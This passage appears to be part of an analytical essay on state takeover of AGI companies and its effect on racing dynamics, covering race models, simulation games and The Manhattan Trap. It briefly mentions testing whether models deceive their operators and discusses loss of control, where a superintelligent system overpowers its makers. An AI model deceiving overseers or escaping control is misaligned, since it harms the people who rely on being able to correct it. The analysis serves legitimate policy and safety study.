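| **States would not or could not take over** | Governments pay little attention, or lack the will or ability to act | Much more attention, and no attempt at takeover | Wrong about attention, right so far about will, untested on ability |
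| **China's party-state already controlled its AI firms** | Officials can decide what the firms do | Officials controlled public releases but exempted much research | Right about releases, unsupported for research |

Leung's view was the most accurate, but part of it was easy to get right. Governments steer nearly every large industry, so in any quiet year they were likely to steer AI companies without buying them. Her more specific prediction about export controls deserves more credit, though it was not an exact match, because she had written about AI products, knowledge and talent, and the October rules restricted chips.

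The fourth view was common enough in 2023 that writers could state it in passing. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* describes China's chosen AI companies as ostensibly private but widely understood to be an extension of the state. China's August measures, like the travel rules of 2026, count slightly against this view, because a state with complete control would have had little need for them.

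### Why 2023 was a weak test

Bostrom's prediction applied only once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might arrive soon, and in 2023 they still disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. According to Hogarth, Hinton thought AGI might conceivably be less than five years away, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and LeCun mocked the letter.

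A year without a seizure can be very weak evidence against the seizure view. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a forecaster starts out thinking the seizure view and the steering view are equally likely to be right. In a year when officials do not believe AGI is near, the seizure view implies a 99% chance of no seizure and the steering view implies 99.5%. If no seizure happens that year, her confidence in the seizure view should fall from 50% to 49.9%.

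Now suppose officials publicly say AGI is two years away, and the chance of a year without a seizure is then only 40% under the seizure view, against 95% under the steering view. If a year then passed without a seizure, her confidence in the seizure view should fall to about 30%. The year 2023 was much more like the first case.

Even Aschenbrenner, the strongest later supporter of the view, placed the decisive moment after 2023. He wrote in Situational Awareness that it would take a couple more leaps like that year's, in both model capabilities and public discussion, before it became clear that AGI was close.

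No government attempted a takeover in 2023, so the arguments about whether one could carry it out also remained untested. The British government did recruit people who understood frontier models. This weakens the argument that governments lack the skill, but only slightly, because testing a model that a company has agreed to share is much easier than running the company.

### How analysts revised their views

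The year's events did change some minds about how much governments would do. Two days after Biden signed his order, Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, cited the order, the summit, the open letters and the press coverage to argue that past accounts had too often assumed society would ignore the danger until it was too late. He thought dangerous capabilities were unlikely to appear without warning, so governments would have time to study them and respond. Because he thought substantial regulation would probably come anyway, he wanted people worried about AI to spend less effort demanding it and more on making it thoughtful and well targeted.

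Commenters underneath gave several reasons why forecasters had underestimated governments. One blamed the libertarian politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many forecasters lived, and an assumption that takeoff would be too fast for politics to matter. Another thought that people who found the danger obvious in 2021 had taken the lack of action as a sign that governments were incapable, when officials had not yet understood the evidence. The second explanation is more useful for predicting a takeover, because it implies that governments may move quickly once they understand.

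A third commenter wondered whether the new policies resulted partly from years of work by groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute. If so, the old expectation of neglect may have been a reasonable guess about what governments would do without prompting. It would also mean that officials' future reactions depend on who advises them.

The main reply to Barnett was that government attention did not amount to control. Harrison Durland, a commenter, asked how often political talk had led to action in similar cases. He feared that governments would delay or weaken their measures, or divert them to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. Another commenter was more encouraged, because Britain's new institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators. Nobody had yet shown a clear case of a model hiding its real goals, so officials were at least taking a speculative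 danger seriously. Greg Colbourn agreed but worried that a moratorium on AGI had not been under consideration at Bletchley.

The later record supports both sides. Britain's institute was still testing the strongest models in 2026, but the American reporting requirement had ended by early 2025. Barnett himself had acknowledged that regulators might respond badly. He thought the level of regulation in 2023 mattered less than whether governments could adjust it as they learned more about the models and how hard they were to control.

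His argument was about regulation, so a reader can accept all of it and still think a takeover unlikely. Participants in a later forecasting exercise, *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, took roughly this view. They put the chance that the US government would nationalize a company midway through building a very advanced AI system at 4%, and the chance that it would legally compel a company to build one at 3%. They considered it somewhat more likely, at 9%, that a contractor would build the system for the government. The participants were very unsure of their figures, and one central forecast of 34% had a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

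## How the prospect of takeover changed expectations about racing

Companies, investors and rival governments can react to the mere prospect of a takeover, so its effect on the race is worth considering even if the chance of one is only a few percent. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. They did not discuss nationalization, but a takeover would change almost every quantity in their model.

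### How much safety a team gives up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

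A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains little by cutting precautions if *µ* is large, because the teams are then usually far apart in capability. If *µ* is close to zero, all the teams are about equally capable and the least careful one wins.

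Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *es*. The team therefore gains ε*es*/*µ*.
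2. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.
3. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so no team wants to move from there.

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so doubling either one has the same effect.

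If each team knows its own capability *c* but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader considers only the capability gap between itself and the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe by more than that gap, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level falls to the gap divided by *e*.

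More enmity always raises the risk in this model, and making skill more important always lowers it. Extra teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In the model, the race is surprisingly safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers had little idea how hard AI would be to build. The leading developers of 2026 know much more about where they stand, so the model's other two cases probably describe them better.

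They advised encouraging groups to merge. A voluntary merger reduces the number of teams and might also reduce enmity. A government that merges its companies to beat another country would also reduce the number of teams, but would probably raise the enmity between those that remain.

### Five firms or two national projects

The table applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. It starts with five private firms that would rather win but would not find a rival's success terrible. Two governments then merge the firms into two national projects. The last three columns give the risk of disaster under each assumption about what the teams know.

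| | Teams | Enmity | Maximum *µ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private firms** | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| **National projects, no more hostile than the firms** | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 49% | 27% |
| **Hostile national projects** | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| **Hostile projects, skill matters more** | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 17% | 47% | 48% |
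| **Hostile projects, skill matters less** | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk a lot if nothing else changes, but tripling the enmity more than cancels this reduction. The two effects balance at an enmity between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on which of three cases describes what the teams know. If only one government merges its firms, leaving three teams, the balance point falls to 0.5 in the first case, so less enmity is needed to cancel the benefit than when both governments merge theirs.

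Secrecy would probably move the race from the last column of the table to the second-to-last, because each national project would know its own progress but hide it from the other. This raises the risk from 27% to 49% if the projects are not very hostile, but hardly changes it if they are very hostile. Governments on reasonably good terms would therefore lose the most by classifying everything.

State funding could raise or lower the risk. It might make skill and equipment matter more to the outcome of the race, which would raise *µ*. But if two governments both buy the best chips and engineers, they might end up almost level, which would lower *µ* and make the outcome depend on who cut more corners on safety.

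The model also does not account for when AGI arrives. Bigger budgets might bring it forward by two years, leaving less time to work out how to make it safe, but the figures in the table would not change. The model assumes equal enmity between all teams, although an American firm presumably minds losing to another American firm less than its government minds losing to China.

### Taxes, luck and falling behind

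Teams in the 2013 model pay nothing to compete. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, instead used an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. They conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that there will probably never be many of them because AGI is so difficult. An intermediate prize makes the race more attractive.

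Suppose winning the race to AGI is worth $1 trillion to a company, and a weaker developer has a 10% chance of winning. The developer should enter if the research costs less than $100 billion. If losers can sell what they have built for $50 billion, it should be willing to spend up to $145 billion. If losers get nothing and a tax takes half the winner's $1 trillion, it should spend no more than $50 billion.

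Naudé and Dimitri ask whether governments should tax AI or nationalize it, and recommend steering its development through taxes and public procurement. They argue that these would reduce the payoff, raise the amount of research a team needs to compete, and reward teams for cooperating. Both tools would work much less well after a takeover, since a government gains nothing by taxing its own project, and officials who fear a decisive weapon will not abandon the project because it has become less profitable. Naudé and Dimitri also find that more teams compete when the strongest one tries to maximize its chance of success rather than its profit, which is a fair description of a national project.

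*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changed the 2013 model's assumption that the team with the best score always wins, because real research involves luck. It limited the race to two states and added a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, a state has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 99% if *m* is 10.

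In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so openness is usually safer than secrecy.

State takeover could make AGI development more secretive, because governments classify research. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and indecisive when developers have to search widely for an idea that works. If AGI comes from making today's systems larger, secrecy between national projects might do less harm than their general result suggests, or even some good, but if it needs a new idea, secrecy would probably make the race more dangerous.

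How a state behaves once it has fallen behind also depends on hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a state that is behind holds off deploying unless it catches up, provided that the competitors are only moderately adversarial or the state that is behind is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for worrying about the competitor that is behind.

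In these models, a bigger lead is safer only if the other side can tolerate losing. People who want a merger to secure a big lead tend to assume that it is always safer.

### Reactions before a takeover

A company that expects the state to seize it may rush to release its model first. Suppose Merrow, a hypothetical developer, is 15 months from release, including six months of testing, and expects officials to arrive in 12 months. If it cuts testing to two months, it can release the model in month 11. Nobody has shown that a company rushed for this reason, and it would be hard to show because competition also makes companies rush. A company that expected full compensation would have less reason to rush.

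A company may also hide its progress to make it harder for the state to time a seizure. The growing secrecy of the leading developers is poor evidence of this motive, because competition explains it just as well.

There is better evidence that companies court the state. OpenAI is on record as having offered a 5% stake, but its motive is undocumented. It may have hoped to avoid harsher treatment, as Kalash's argument implies, or it may simply have wanted the state's support.

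Investors who expect a seizure should invest less. If they think there is a 20% chance that the state will take a company and pay half its value, they should pay 10% less for the shares. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest model, a smaller prize would drive out weaker teams first, so the fear of takeover could by itself reduce the number of competitors. The evidence so far suggests that investors have not held back. They gave Anthropic its trillion-dollar valuation after months of open conflict between the company and the government. They may have thought a takeover unlikely, or expected the Fifth Amendment to protect them.

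The most dangerous reaction to a takeover would come from a rival government. Officials in Beijing can believe that an American company wants customers, but they would find this much harder to believe of a project that Washington had just seized. They might start a similar project or try to sabotage the American one, as the United States and Israel reportedly did to Iran's nuclear programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A rival might overestimate a seized American project just as badly.

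No government has yet seized an AGI developer, so there is no real case of a rival's response. People have acted it out, however.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about a race to very advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presented a similar role-play game and argued that such games can illuminate plausible futures and identify critical decision points. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

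Two of the four teams played the American and Chinese governments. The other two played technology companies, one American, such as Microsoft or Alphabet, and one Chinese, such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represented two years, in which a team divided its research effort between projects and could take up to two policy actions, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a nationalization. Teams could keep their choices secret. If a team deployed the most advanced kind of AI at the end, a dice roll usually decided whether the system was safe.

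The three facilitators of the games give no exact count of takeovers. In most games, the governments raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships. In "a large minority of games", the two states competed directly, which often required nationalization because the companies were ahead in research.

However, the facilitators count public-private partnerships as nationalization, and companies in the American partnerships often kept the final decision on deployment. Many of these partnerships would count as steering under a stricter definition. American players rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, and the facilitators think this was because companies had become so rich and influential by the later stages.

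Nationalization sometimes helped, and the facilitators thought it was the most effective solution to the coordination problem, especially when the two governments also had an agreement. But only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and secret defections were common. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, competition over chips led China to invade Taiwan.

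No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This is some evidence against assuming that a project with time to spare will use it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a game ends after the last turn. A player who waits may run out of turns, and players don't have to live with what happens after the game, whereas presidents and chief executives expect to live with the results of their decisions.

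Some findings also came partly from the rules. An American team that tried to nationalize a company had to pass an extra check, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The designers set up the game so that companies would get ahead of governments that did not act early. They also ran the games, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

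The players were better informed than most people, and at least 39 games included some with expert knowledge. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already worried a great deal about AI. The games are fairly good evidence of how such people expect a race to go. The games also made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if a treaty protected the independence of Western states.

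### Whether one project would slow down

People who favour a single national project think it would have time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued that a project with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Its head could order everyone to stop for three months, whereas the heads of five companies would have to trust one another to do the same. Good security might also preserve the lead, since a rival could catch up by stealing the latest model. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events in the Intelligence Rising games.

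*Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports part of this. In its model, advancing the technology exposes all firms to the same hazard. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will quit first. A merger would end the war of attrition within one country, but the remaining competitor would be a foreign state with a secret project, which is probably harder to monitor than a domestic company.

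The opposite view is that states would speed up AGI development by bringing money and hostility. The leading companies already have plenty of money, but a government can supply things they cannot easily buy, such as priority access to the country's chips and fast permits for power stations. Officials who had justified a takeover by pointing to China would also find it awkward to announce a pause a year later.

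Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out this view most fully. They accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of an American project usually assume: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a race is then extremely dangerous for three reasons:

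- *War*: a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, because it might disable the rival's nuclear deterrent.
- *Loss of control*: a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control is hardest.
- *Concentration of power*: whoever controlled such a system would have so much power at home that democratic checks would probably not survive.

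They allow three exceptions to the argument about war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, but this is probably impossible because it would need so much equipment. Or the rival might think it can win the race itself, in which case the race is close and the American project has little time for safety. If none of these applies, the rival might try a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories and hope that the United States would not risk nuclear war in response.

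Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. The table compares it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma, using invented scores for how much a state likes each outcome.

| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 4 | 3 |
| **It races, the other holds back** | 3 | 4 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 2 |
| **It holds back, the other races** | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. In the trust dilemma, with these scores, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 50%. If Washington took over its AGI companies, a rival's estimate of that chance could fall below 50%, even if Washington only wanted to make the companies safer.

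Assurances from a rival can persuade a state to stop racing only if it prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A president who thinks American engineers can control a superintelligence, and who does not fear an attack, will prefer winning alone. He is then in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances from China will not make him stop racing.

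The evidence that arms races lead to war is also mixed, which weakens the argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues review studies that reach different conclusions. One found that most arms races make conflict more likely, but not those between bitter rivals or involving nuclear weapons. An AI race between the United States and China might fit both exceptions, though no earlier race threatened to make nuclear deterrence useless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a more ordinary route to war, in which a race worsens existing tensions and makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

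Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. This is doubtful while companies do the work, since they use the same clusters to train commercial products and would use them to train any dangerous successor. A takeover might make verification easier by moving the research to one known site that inspectors could visit, though that site would also be easier to attack.

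Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are also fairly hopeful. They model states that choose between racing and pausing, and argue that self-interest could lead those states to a moratorium. Their model includes the size of the winner's advantage, so officials who accept the mathematics could still draw different conclusions if they disagree about how decisive superintelligence would be.

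The historical record is less encouraging. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials preferred for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of verified limits, but might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

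All these arrangements would require governments to control their own developers fairly tightly, because a state cannot promise that nobody on its territory is building superintelligence unless it can stop them. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore an argument against taking over companies in order to race, not against state control as such. The order of events could matter a great deal. If two governments agree on limits and then direct their companies to keep to them, each takeover reassures the other side. But if one government seizes its companies before offering to negotiate, its rival has to decide whether to believe the offer while the project is already running.
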